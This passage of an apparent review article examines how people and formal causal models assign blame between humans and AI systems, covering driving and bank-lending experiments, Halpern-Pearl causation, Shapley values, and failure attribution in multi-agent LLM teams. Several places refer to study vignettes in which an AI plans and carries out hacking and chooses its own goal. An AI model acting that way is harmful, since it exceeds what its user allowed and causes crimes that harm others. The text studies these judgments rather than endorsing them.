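Carro and Lagnado suggest that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans in it, but their fifth study makes this doubtful. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, and added no new person. Brown's rating for cause fell even further, from 50.9 to 25.0. Perhaps each extra item on the list, whether a person or a piece of software, makes a minor contributor look less important. The researchers recruited the compared groups separately, and the later groups were on average seven to nine years older, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain.

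### Driving studies in which the machine gets more blame

Most of the findings so far that people blame the human more come from stories in which a human and a machine share a task. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) wrote stories with a single driver, either human or machine, whose mistake causes a crash. Across two studies with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistake. The difference was small, and inconclusive for simple situations in the second study. The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

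Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought the machine slightly more likely to make a mistake, which is evidence against the explanation that they blamed it more because they expected it to drive better. The researchers asked about this after the stories about crashes, which may have influenced the answers. They could not rule out that people hold machines to a higher standard. Participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, which fits that idea.

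The first study in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* also found more blame for the automated car than for the human-driven one in five of six crash scenarios. Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, compared driving with air traffic control. Carro and Lagnado summarise the driving result as less blame for humans than for systems.

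### Explaining the conflict

The simplest explanation is that people blame whoever broke a rule. It accounts for the largest differences in these experiments, including the gap of more than 60 points between the driver who caused a bad intervention and the one who did nothing wrong. It also explains why the AI gets more blame than Brown when Brown makes an innocent request and the AI commits a crime. But it can't explain why a human gets more blame than a machine for the same failure, as in the missed interventions and the swapped bank stories.

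A person's role might explain some of that. Having the last chance to prevent the crash seems to matter little. In the five studies by Awad and Levine, the secondary driver got between 7 points less and 2 points more blame than the primary driver, other things being equal. A clear duty may matter more. In the stories by Beckers and colleagues, the car asks the driver to take over, so it can look as if the car did its part and only the driver failed. That would help explain why the gap in their results is several times as large as the one for missed interventions.

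Autonomy fits the overall pattern well, but the bank stories don't isolate it. People see the lending AI as having little freedom and hold the human more responsible, whereas the hacking AI makes its own decision and gets more blame than its user. When the AI in the bank stories has less freedom, it is because Brown has ordered a crime, so his guilt changes along with the AI's freedom. If blame simply rose with autonomy, the AI's ratings should also have gone up when it gained even more freedom and chose its own goal, but they stayed almost the same.

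The meaning of a blame rating depends on the response scale. With separate scales, a participant can give the human and the AI 90 each, or 10 each. A single slider that divides blame between them allows neither answer. A higher share for the human on the slider could also mean either more blame for the human or less for the AI.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the first study of missed interventions, two human drivers got almost equal ratings, so each had half of the total. When the primary driver was a human and the secondary driver a machine, they got 77.7 and 53.5, which makes the human's share 59%. When the machine was primary, the human's share was 56%. On a slider, these would look like increases of 6 to 9 points for the human, close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found. But the human's own rating had changed by only 4 points in one case and 1 in the other, and most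 of the increase in the share came from the machine's lower rating. So when an employee seems to take on more responsibility for working with an AI, the AI may simply be getting less of it. (People may not use sliders in the way this calculation assumes.)

The driving and bank studies both used separate scales but reached different results, so the scale cannot explain the whole conflict. Brown's falling scores also show that ratings on separate scales are not fully independent.

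The results for single drivers remain the hardest to reconcile. People may expect more of a machine that drives alone than of one with a human supervisor. But in the second study by Awad and colleagues, a human and a machine that each drove alone and failed to swerve got nearly the same rating, 75.7 and 75.6. The gap that Franklin and colleagues found may depend on the particular stories they used.

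### What the ratings say about jurors and the public

Awad and Levine predict that juries will tend to absolve carmakers when the human and the car both fail, and therefore argue that federal rules, not verdicts, should set safety standards. The experiments give some support for expecting juries to blame the driver more, but not for expecting them to absolve the carmaker. Even in the studies with the largest gaps, participants gave the machine about 50 to 60 points out of 100. In the national sample, which most closely resembles a jury pool, the driver's and the machine's scores were less than 3 points apart. The Benavides jury assigned the driver twice Tesla's share of responsibility but also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

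Franklin and colleagues argue that small differences in blame can matter, because news coverage and social influence may magnify them until most people blame the same party. That is plausible, but their studies didn't test it.

Jurors also judge under different conditions from the participants in these studies, who spend a few minutes on a story, are usually paid less than a pound or a dollar, and accept the facts as given. Jurors hear experts disagree about the facts, receive instructions on the law and have to persuade one another. Awad and Levine note that research comparing hypothetical stories with real life has produced mixed results. The differences are largest in what people say they would do themselves, and not necessarily in how they judge others, which is reassuring for studies of blame.

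A verdict form that requires percentages totaling 100% is more like the slider than the separate scales. Slider studies may therefore be better for predicting how jurors divide damages, and separate scales for finding out whether the public thinks a carmaker did something seriously wrong. A realistic slider study would have to let participants assign responsibility to the company. In the lending experiments, participants could not assign any to the bank that put the AI in the team or to the firm that built it.

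These experiments do not establish who ought to be blamed. On the standard view, software cannot deserve blame, yet participants gave cars 50 points or more. They may have meant the manufacturer, since Awad and Levine found similar ratings for the car and the company, or they may have used "blame" the way people blame a storm for damage. The average ratings do not show which they meant.

The experiments can show that people ignore a factor such as a driver's ability to respond, but the claim that this factor matters morally comes from an argument about fairness. Nyilasy and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they say that participants should have split responsibility equally because the story gave no reason to blame either teammate. Someone could reply that an employee who works with an AI normally has a duty to check it, and so deserves more than half of the responsibility. Deciding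 between these views would require knowing what the bank had asked the employee to check and whether there was time to do it.

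## Formal tests of whether an act caused a harm

Ratings and verdicts mix judgements about causes with judgements about blame. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to isolate the causal part with explicit tests. The simplest is the but-for test, which appeared earlier in the Key Largo case. It is easy to apply to Dana's crash, which would not have happened if either failure had been absent, so both failures are but-for causes.

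The test breaks down when either failure alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the van is standing just past a bend on a wet road. The software can brake only gently, but it can start before Dana has had time to react. The car will stop in time only if the software brakes at once and Dana then brakes hard. Neither does, and the car hits the van. If only one of them had braked, the car would still have hit it. So neither failure is a but-for cause, and Dana and the carmaker can each truthfully say that doing better would have made no difference.

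### Writing the two crashes as equations

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and with equations that show how some variables determine others. These crashes need three variables:

- S is 1 if the system fails to brake and 0 if it brakes.
- D is 1 if the driver fails to brake and 0 if she brakes.
- C is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not.

In the first crash, both failures are necessary, so C = min(S, D). In the second, either is enough, so C = max(S, D). The actual values of S and D are 1 in both crashes.

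The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Changing S can change C, but a crash for some unrelated reason would not make S equal to 1. Whatever determines S and D, such as the software's training and the address on Dana's screen, goes into a background variable, whose value is called the context. Background factors cannot count as causes in the model.

To find out what would have happened if Dana had braked, the modeller replaces the equation for D with D = 0, keeps the other equations and solves the system again. This change, written [D ← 0], gives C = 0 in the first crash and C = 1 in the second.

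### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Their definition has three versions: the original of 2001, an update of 2005, and a simpler one that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed later. Let M be the model, u the context and φ the harm. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in that model and context, and ¬ means "not". In the modified version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

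1. The act and the harm both happened: $(M,u) \models X = x$ and $(M,u) \models \varphi$.
2. Some change to X would have prevented the harm while a set of other variables, W, kept the values w that they actually had: $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. This stops "Dana failed to brake and hummed" from counting as a cause.

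X can be one variable or several, and W can be empty. The second condition is the but-for test, except that some of the facts may be held fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that this seems somewhat ad hoc at first, but defends it as a powerful idea.

The earlier versions differ only in the second condition. They let the modeller give W values that it did not actually have, for instance by imagining that the other party behaved well. To avoid counting too many things as causes, they also require that the harm still happen in the imagined situation if X keeps its actual value. The 2005 update made that requirement stricter because of a counterexample in which A loads B's gun, B never fires it, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The original version counted A's loading of B's gun as a cause of the death.

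In the first crash, all the versions agree with the but-for test. Changing S to 0 gives C = min(0, 1) = 0, so the system's failure is a cause. The same calculation shows that Dana's failure is also a cause.

In the second crash, the original and updated versions let the modeller suppose that Dana braked. Whether the crash happens then depends only on the system, since max(1, 0) = 1 and max(0, 0) = 0. The system's failure is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Dana's. The modified version does not allow the supposition, because Dana did not brake. With D kept at 1, changing S to 0 leaves C at 1. Only changing both variables prevents the crash, so the cause is the pair of failures, and each failure is just part of a cause. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

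| Test | First crash: both failures needed | Second crash: either failure enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one failure at a time | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Original and updated definitions | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Modified definition | Both are causes | The pair is the cause |

Freezing the facts is most useful when one failure causes the harm before another can. Suppose that a driver overrides his car's automation by pressing the accelerator and hits a house, as happened near Houston. Suppose also, though nobody has shown this, that the automation would have hit the house anyway. Under the but-for test, the driver did not cause the crash, because it would have happened without him. But the automation did not drive the car into the house, because it was not in control. If the modeller keeps that fact fixed and removes the pressed accelerator, there is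 no crash, so pressing it was a cause. The software flaw was not a cause, since removing it changes nothing whichever facts stay fixed, although an engineer should still repair it.

Some legal scholars prefer the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of events that all occurred. In the second crash, each failure is sufficient by itself, so both count as causes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) objects that the test never defines "sufficient". If Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works, the poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it still look sufficient for her death. Richard Wright, who developed the test, replies that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact is critical, but believes a proper definition of sufficiency would need structural equations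 or something like them.

### Degree of responsibility

Under all of these tests, an act either is a cause or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on the act alone. Anything that is not a cause gets a score of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters gets a score of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each voter gets 1/6.

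In the first crash, each party's failure is decisive without any other change, so Dana and the system both get 1. In the second, each party's failure would be decisive only if the other had braked, so both get 1/2. The degrees need not add up to 1. They total 2 in the first crash, 1 in the second and 11/6 for the eleven voters. So a degree of 1/2 does not mean half of the responsibility, and a jury whose percentages must total 100% could not use these numbers directly. Rescaling them would give each party 50% in both crashes and erase the difference between the two cases.

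A party's degree of responsibility can also fall because somebody else failed too. If preventing the wet-road crash had also required a third safeguard, and that safeguard had failed, each of the three would get 1/3, although Dana and the software would have done nothing differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this conflicts with a standard principle of American tort law, under which a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

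The measure does not account for how badly anyone behaved. In the first crash, a driver who was drunk and a driver who was sneezing would both get 1. It also does not account for the size of a contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. They give both people 1/2, which seems to be a slip. The porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both should get 1. They propose weighting the variables, but the weights make no difference when removing either act would have prevented the harm. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing a total, is another way to refine the measure.

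### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known, but people act without knowing them all. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_i \Pr(i) \times \text{degree of responsibility in situation } i$$

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which of them does. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

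In the first crash, suppose Dana believes the system fails to brake for a stopped van 1% of the time. If it fails, looking away makes her decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1. If it works, there is no crash, so her degree of responsibility is 0. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. Suppose also that a designer releases software that will miss the van, expecting 30% of drivers to be inattentive. By the same calculation, the designer's degree of blame is 0.3. Dana and the system have equal degrees of responsibility for this crash, but the designer has 30 times as much blame as Dana.

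In the second crash, Dana is more to blame than the designer, the reverse of the first. If the system works, Dana's failure is enough to cause the crash, so her degree of responsibility is 1. If the system also fails, her degree is 1/2. Her blame is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.995. The designer's is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. Trusting the system almost removes Dana's blame when the car can stop without her, but increases it when the car can't.

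These figures cover a single encounter with a stopped van, but a designer's decision applies to every car that runs the software. If ten cars each meet a stopped van, and each driver independently has a 30% chance of being inattentive, the probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. That is the designer's degree of blame for there being any crash. The designer's degree of blame for one crash can therefore be low even when the decision was almost certain to hurt someone.

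### Should the driver's trust be an excuse?

Dana's figure of 0.01 depends entirely on her belief, which might be unreasonable. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor believed, but quite high if it is calculated from what the doctor should have known, because the danger is well documented and a simple test would have revealed the patient's condition. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and which set to use is a matter for argument in court.

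The San Antonio crash shows why the choice matters. Because Ford's manual left out the cruise control's limitation with stationary vehicles, a driver could reasonably have thought a failure unlikely. If the manual had explained the limitation clearly, a driver who should have read it might have to put the chance of failure at an illustrative 90%, and the degree of blame would rise from 0.01 to 0.9. A carmaker that hides a weakness therefore makes its drivers less blameworthy, which seems right.

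It is less clear that a driver should be excused for correctly believing that failures are rare. The Level 2 driver has to watch the road because the system occasionally fails. A drunk driver may also know that most drunk journeys end without a death, but nobody thinks this makes drunk driving nearly blameless. The formula measures how likely the act was to be decisive, and leaves out the driver's duty and how easily she could have done otherwise. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, both of which moral judgement seems to need.

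Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference action, then discount the result if the action saves costs. If we compare Dana looking at the screen in the first crash with her looking at the road, the result before any discount is again 0.01, so the comparison alone does not solve the problem.

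Qi and colleagues also judge an AI system by what it should have known. In their main case, the AI decides by itself when it is confident and refers the decision to a person when it is not. If it makes a confident mistake that the person would have made too, they still hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, because they think the AI should always consider asking for help. This standard assigns responsibility for an outcome that asking would not have changed, so it departs from the idea that responsibility requires a causal contribution, though it may be a sensible standard for designers.

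### How norms rank the causes

Two cases can have the same equations and still seem different. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses an experiment about an office where administrative assistants may take pens from a receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving none, and the receptionist cannot write down an important message. Both acts were necessary, as in the first crash, but participants agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did.

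Halpern and Hitchcock explain such judgements by adding a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal. Normal can mean common, morally or legally required, or consistent with how a machine is supposed to work. They count an act as a cause only if there is a possible situation, at least as normal as what actually happened, in which changing the act prevents the harm. The more normal that situation is, the more strongly the act counts as a cause.

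In the first crash, the ranking depends on whether the modeller takes "normal" to mean common or in keeping with one's duties. The situation that makes Dana's failure a cause is one in which the system still fails but she brakes. The situation that makes the system's failure a cause is one in which she still looks away but the system brakes. Suppose the system fails 1% of the time, 30% of drivers look away, and the two are independent. If normal means common, the first situation has a probability of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 and the second 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297, so the system's failure is the better cause. If normal means in keeping with one's duties, Dana's failure is the better cause, because the second situation includes a driver who is breaking a rule, while the first includes only a machine with a known limitation. The NTSB's practice of naming the driver first fits this second ranking.

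Norms can even stop something from counting as a cause. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the Key Largo crash. If so, braking in time would have been less normal than failing to brake, and on Halpern and Hitchcock's account the failure becomes a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, rather than a cause. Halpern points out that legal standards often set the norm. If a seat belt breaks, it may count as a cause of death if it was weaker than the law required, but if it met the standard, people will blame the force of the crash. The US braking standard that takes effect in 2029 could have a similar effect. A new car that hits a stationary vehicle at 60 mph today may be performing normally, but one that does so under the standard's test conditions after 2029 will be defective, even though the equations for the crash are the same.

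People who are known to be unreliable raise a harder problem. Suppose a homeowner asks a careless neighbour to water the flowers, and the neighbour forgets. In a footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether someone can escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They suspect that the neighbour is just as culpable, but that people will assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing such a person. A company that relies on drivers it knows to be inattentive is in much the same position as the homeowner.

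### Who chooses the variables?

One objection is that the modeller can get almost any answer by choosing the right model. The choice of variables creates this problem even without a ranking, and Halpern admits that the ranking makes it worse, because a suitable ranking can turn any cause into a non-cause.

In a model of the San Antonio crash with only S, D and C, Ford's attention timer cannot be a cause because it is part of the background. The timer becomes a but-for cause if the modeller adds a variable for whether it ignores short glances, and an equation by which a stricter timer would have made the driver look up in time. Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the outcome chosen. On the NTSB's figures, braking as early as the new standard implies would have made the collision much slower without preventing it. Compared with braking that early, the failure to brake was not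 a but-for cause of the collision, though it probably was a but-for cause of the death.

Adding detail to a causal model does not guarantee a stable answer. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs an artificial, endless series of models, each extending the one before, in which the answer to "Is A a cause of B?" alternates between no and yes. Halpern and Pearl concede in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose.

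Halpern regards this as an advantage. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a crash on a sharp bend, a road engineer may focus on the bend and a politician on the legal drinking age, and each can learn from their own model what to do differently next time. That is a good defence if the purpose is prevention, since Ford can change the timer whatever the driver did wrong. It is less reassuring in court, where each side will choose the model that suits it but the court can reach only one judgment. Still, if both sides make their models explicit, the court can see whether they disagree about a fact, such as whether an alert would have worked, or only about which facts to include.

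### What the theory proves and what it takes as given

Halpern proves that every single-variable but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition, and that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two. Deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model, though with three variables it takes a minute by hand. No theorem shows that any version captures what "cause" means. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and can only show that it is useful and handles the standard examples well.

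The theorems also take the equations as given. Engineers can often supply them for the car by working out braking distances or rerunning the software in a simulator, but the driver's behaviour is harder to model. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) points out that when chance affects what agents do, several models can fit the same process perfectly but give different results for what would have happened on a particular occasion. For example, an experiment might show that a stricter alert makes 80% of distracted drivers look up, but not whether the driver in San Antonio would have been one of them. The paper also shows that the definition can pick out the wrong causes when agents act in turn.

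## Dividing responsibility across agents and over time

The equations for Dana's two crashes represent each failure as a single yes-or-no variable. In a real crash, the car and the driver usually act in turn many times, as they did in San Antonio, with its repeated alerts and glances. Each also had incomplete information there, since the manual left out a limitation of the cruise control and the car classed a distracted driver as attentive. Early actions also limit later ones, for instance when a system switches off too late for the driver to respond usefully. A model with two yes-or-no variables can show that both parties eventually failed, but not that one failure helped cause the other.

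### The Shapley value

Many methods for dividing a joint result use the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the parties join a group one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{G \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|G|!\,(n-|G|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(G \cup \{i\}) - v(G)\big]$$

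Here N is the set of all n parties, and v(G) is the harm that would occur if only the parties in G failed. The fraction is the share of orderings of the parties in which exactly the members of G come before party i.

Dana's motorway crash needed both failures, so v is 1 when both fail and 0 otherwise. There are only two orders:

| Order of joining | Software adds | Dana adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software, then Dana | 0 | 1 |
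| Dana, then software | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the wet-road crash, where either failure alone was enough to cause the crash, the first party to join adds the whole harm and the second adds nothing. Each party's average is again 1/2, so the Shapley value does not distinguish the two crashes, although the degree of responsibility does.

The case for the Shapley value rests on a theorem from 1985, which Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) restate in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. It is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

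- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Invariance:** a party that contributes nothing gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** parties that contribute equally get equal shares.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** a party's share depends only on what it adds, and never falls when that rises.

Fairness requires the shares of responsibility to add up to the whole harm, because a rule without this condition can leave part of the harm unassigned or count it twice. Like a jury's percentages, the condition makes sense for damages but not for blame, since there is no fixed amount of criticism to divide.

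The shares also depend on who counts as a party, even when Dana's conduct is the same. Suppose the car failed to brake because of two faults, either of which would have disabled the brakes. If the carmaker is one party, Dana's share is 1/2. If two suppliers are each answerable for one fault, each gets 1/6 and Dana gets 2/3. If the faults were instead in separate safeguards, either of which alone would have stopped the car, Dana and the two suppliers get 1/3 each.

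### Who knew what when they acted

In a 2022 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues account for time and limited knowledge with a model called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent observes only part of it. The agent updates its information state, which is everything it bases its decisions on, and then acts according to its policy. The agents' actions, together with chance, determine the next state. Dana's information state might contain an address and a memory of an empty road, while the car's contains radar readings.

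Once the modeller writes this process as structural equations, the usual tests for causes apply, but two stories show how they go wrong. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and will use the second only if the water is not already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Had he not, he would have poisoned it at the second, so preventing the death means changing both actions. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore the pair of poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time, even though holding back the second time can hardly be part of what killed the victim.

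In the other story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition lets the modeller keep the poison in the wine while moving the antidote there. The victim then lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death, even though the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine.

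Investigators can easily make the same mistake about driver monitoring. Suppose a driver is determined to use her phone and holds it wherever the camera can't see it. An investigator who imagines the camera in a different position but the phone in the same place will conclude that the camera's position caused the crash, even though this driver would have moved the phone.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' revised definition starts from a but-for cause, a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set belongs to the actual cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed scenario. If the agent would have had different information, the action is only a contingency, which the modeller sets to run the test. So the assassin's poisoning of the water is the cause, and his later restraint is a contingency. In the bodyguard's story,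 changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is left out of the set.

To measure an agent's responsibility, they take every such way of preventing the outcome and divide the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the number of actions in the cause and contingency together, leaving out the agent's own contingencies. The degree of responsibility is a weighted average of the results, and different agents' degrees need not add up to 1. Leaving out an agent's own contingencies means that what she would have done later can't lower her responsibility. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, an assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, and one who would have given up gets 1. The new measure gives both of them 1. By the same logic, a driver who looks away is no less responsible if she would have looked away a moment later anyway.

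To compare the definitions, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game in which two agents bid as a team against two opponents. For each game length from four to eight rounds, they examined 50 games that the agents failed to win. In at least half of the six-round games, in which the agents take 12 actions in total, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted two or more actions as parts of a cause, and the but-for test wrongly counted three or more. Correcting the definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the measure. "Wrongly" here means contrary to the paper's own condition about information states, so the experiment is better evidence that the choice of definition matters than that a particular definition is right.

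Even a simple game, a five-round draw, had 19 distinct explanations, each combining a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. Most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the measure included more of these details.

### Harm that runs through someone else's response

A driver's inattention can be a response to the car. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) measure how much of an action's effect comes through other agents' responses. Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. Suppose treatment fails but would probably have succeeded if the AI had recommended something else. That could be because the other treatment was better for the patient, or only because recommending it would have prompted the clinician to step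 in.

To separate these possibilities, the method compares three scenarios:

- **Actual:** what really happened.
- **Alternative:** the AI makes the other recommendation, and everyone responds to it.
- **Mixed:** the AI does what it actually did, but the clinician acts as in the alternative scenario.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in the mixed scenario minus the actual outcome. In simulations, it fell to zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation, as it should. But it was often large even when the clinician's trust in the AI was set fairly high. When replacing an AI action would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8, the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 in close to 40% of cases.

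The same comparison works for a car that makes its driver inattentive. Take some invented figures for encounters with a stopped van, and assume that the software's misses are independent of where the driver is looking:

| | Software misses the van | Driver looks away | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| New software | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Old software, with drivers as inattentive as under the new | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |

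The update lowers the crash rate by 0.1 percentage points. Drivers become less attentive, which raises the rate by 0.8 points, from 0.4% to 1.2%, and better braking then lowers it by 0.9 points, to 0.3%. The drivers' response therefore offsets eight-ninths of the benefit of better braking. After a crash with the new software, a two-switch model would include only the missed van and the inattentive driver, leaving out the carmaker's earlier decision, which made inattention three times as common.

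When several agents respond, their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in simulated sepsis cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the sum of the AI's and the clinician's separate effects differed from their combined effect by as much as 95%. They use the Shapley value to divide the combined effect between the two, and they separately calculate the part of an action's effect that runs through the patient's condition.

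Who should answer for an effect depends on what each party could foresee, as well as on how the effect came about. In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Overriding it with drugs that raise blood pressure would have given an 82% chance of success. Of the effect of overriding, 54.4% would have come through the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician and the AI did next. A clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but might not know how a new version of the AI will respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that such a clinician should receive 73.5% of the blame for the action, with the AI's responses accounting for the rest. A carmaker has a much weaker claim to this kind of reduction in blame, because decades of research describe how people respond to automation that rarely fails.

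### What an agent should have known

Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value and actual-cause methods, when applied to people working with AI, tend to assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task. They also object that these methods use the real probabilities of harm instead of holding an AI system to a standard for what it ought to have known.

How fair it is to divide responsibility by contribution depends on which errors are counted. A system that reads 95% of a hospital's X-rays will probably make most of the errors even if it reads them well, so assigning responsibility by share of all errors would be unfair. Counting only the errors that a competent reader would have avoided would be much fairer.

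Their standard for what an AI should know makes a large difference in their study of pneumonia diagnosis, which uses a set of 5,863 chest X-rays. A weak neural network plays the AI and refers images it is unsure about to a stronger network, which plays the doctor. They sort the combined system's 158 errors by whether the AI referred the image and whether the "doctor" would have made the same mistake:

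| What happened | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The AI referred the image, and the doctor got it wrong | 2 | The doctor |
| The AI decided alone, and the doctor would also have got it wrong | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |
| The AI decided alone, and the doctor would have got it right | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |

Under a but-for test, the AI and its designers would be responsible for the 73 errors that referring the case would have prevented. Under Qi and colleagues' standard, which holds that an AI should always consider asking for help, they would also be responsible for the other 83. The doctor would then be responsible for only 2 of the 85 errors that a doctor working alone would also have made.

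The calculation is unusually easy here because the stand-in for the doctor is a stronger network, which Qi and colleagues can run on every image to see what it would have decided. To do the same calculation, a hospital would need a radiologist's opinion on thousands of images that the AI never referred, and the radiologist might do worse with the heavier workload.

### Tracing failures in teams of AI agents

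Teams of language-model agents should be an easier case, because software can log every step and engineers can rerun it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, a collection of 184 failures called Who&When. The task is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

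Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace information backwards from the final failure and pick at most four suspect steps. A language model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate test of 220 failures that records both what each agent received and what it produced.

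| Study and setting | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, same test, hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, same test, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, reading complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, also re-running the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The last two rows come from a different test, in which the tracing method also knew the correct answer to the task. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, so stronger ones may do better, although three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method. Good records help. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy at identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%.

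A method can score well on one of these tests and badly on the other because they define the culprit differently. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake. When one agent makes a mistake that another has the job of catching, Chen and colleagues blame the checker for missing it. If the software in Dana's motorway crash mistook the van for a road sign three seconds before impact, the software is to blame under Zhang and colleagues' rule. Dana is to blame under Chen and colleagues' rule, because watching for such mistakes was her task. Choosing between the rules is a judgement about roles that greater accuracy won't settle.

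Many failures may not have a single faulty agent or step. When *ReCast* (2026) used three language models to label 1,496 failed runs, all three agreed on the faulty step in only 766. One reason, according to *DoVer* (2025), is that an agent team may make several attempts in a single session, each with its own decisive error. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents and steps in the same failure.

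### Replaying software and replaying people

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but many methods never make the correction. Liao and colleagues' verifier and the one in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) judge from the log whether an error was decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead re-runs a step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts, using the Shapley value when steps interact, though it was validated only on synthetic examples. *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes that a repair that works may not be at the earliest cause, and *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) examines what is lost when the replay uses a different system from the deployed one.

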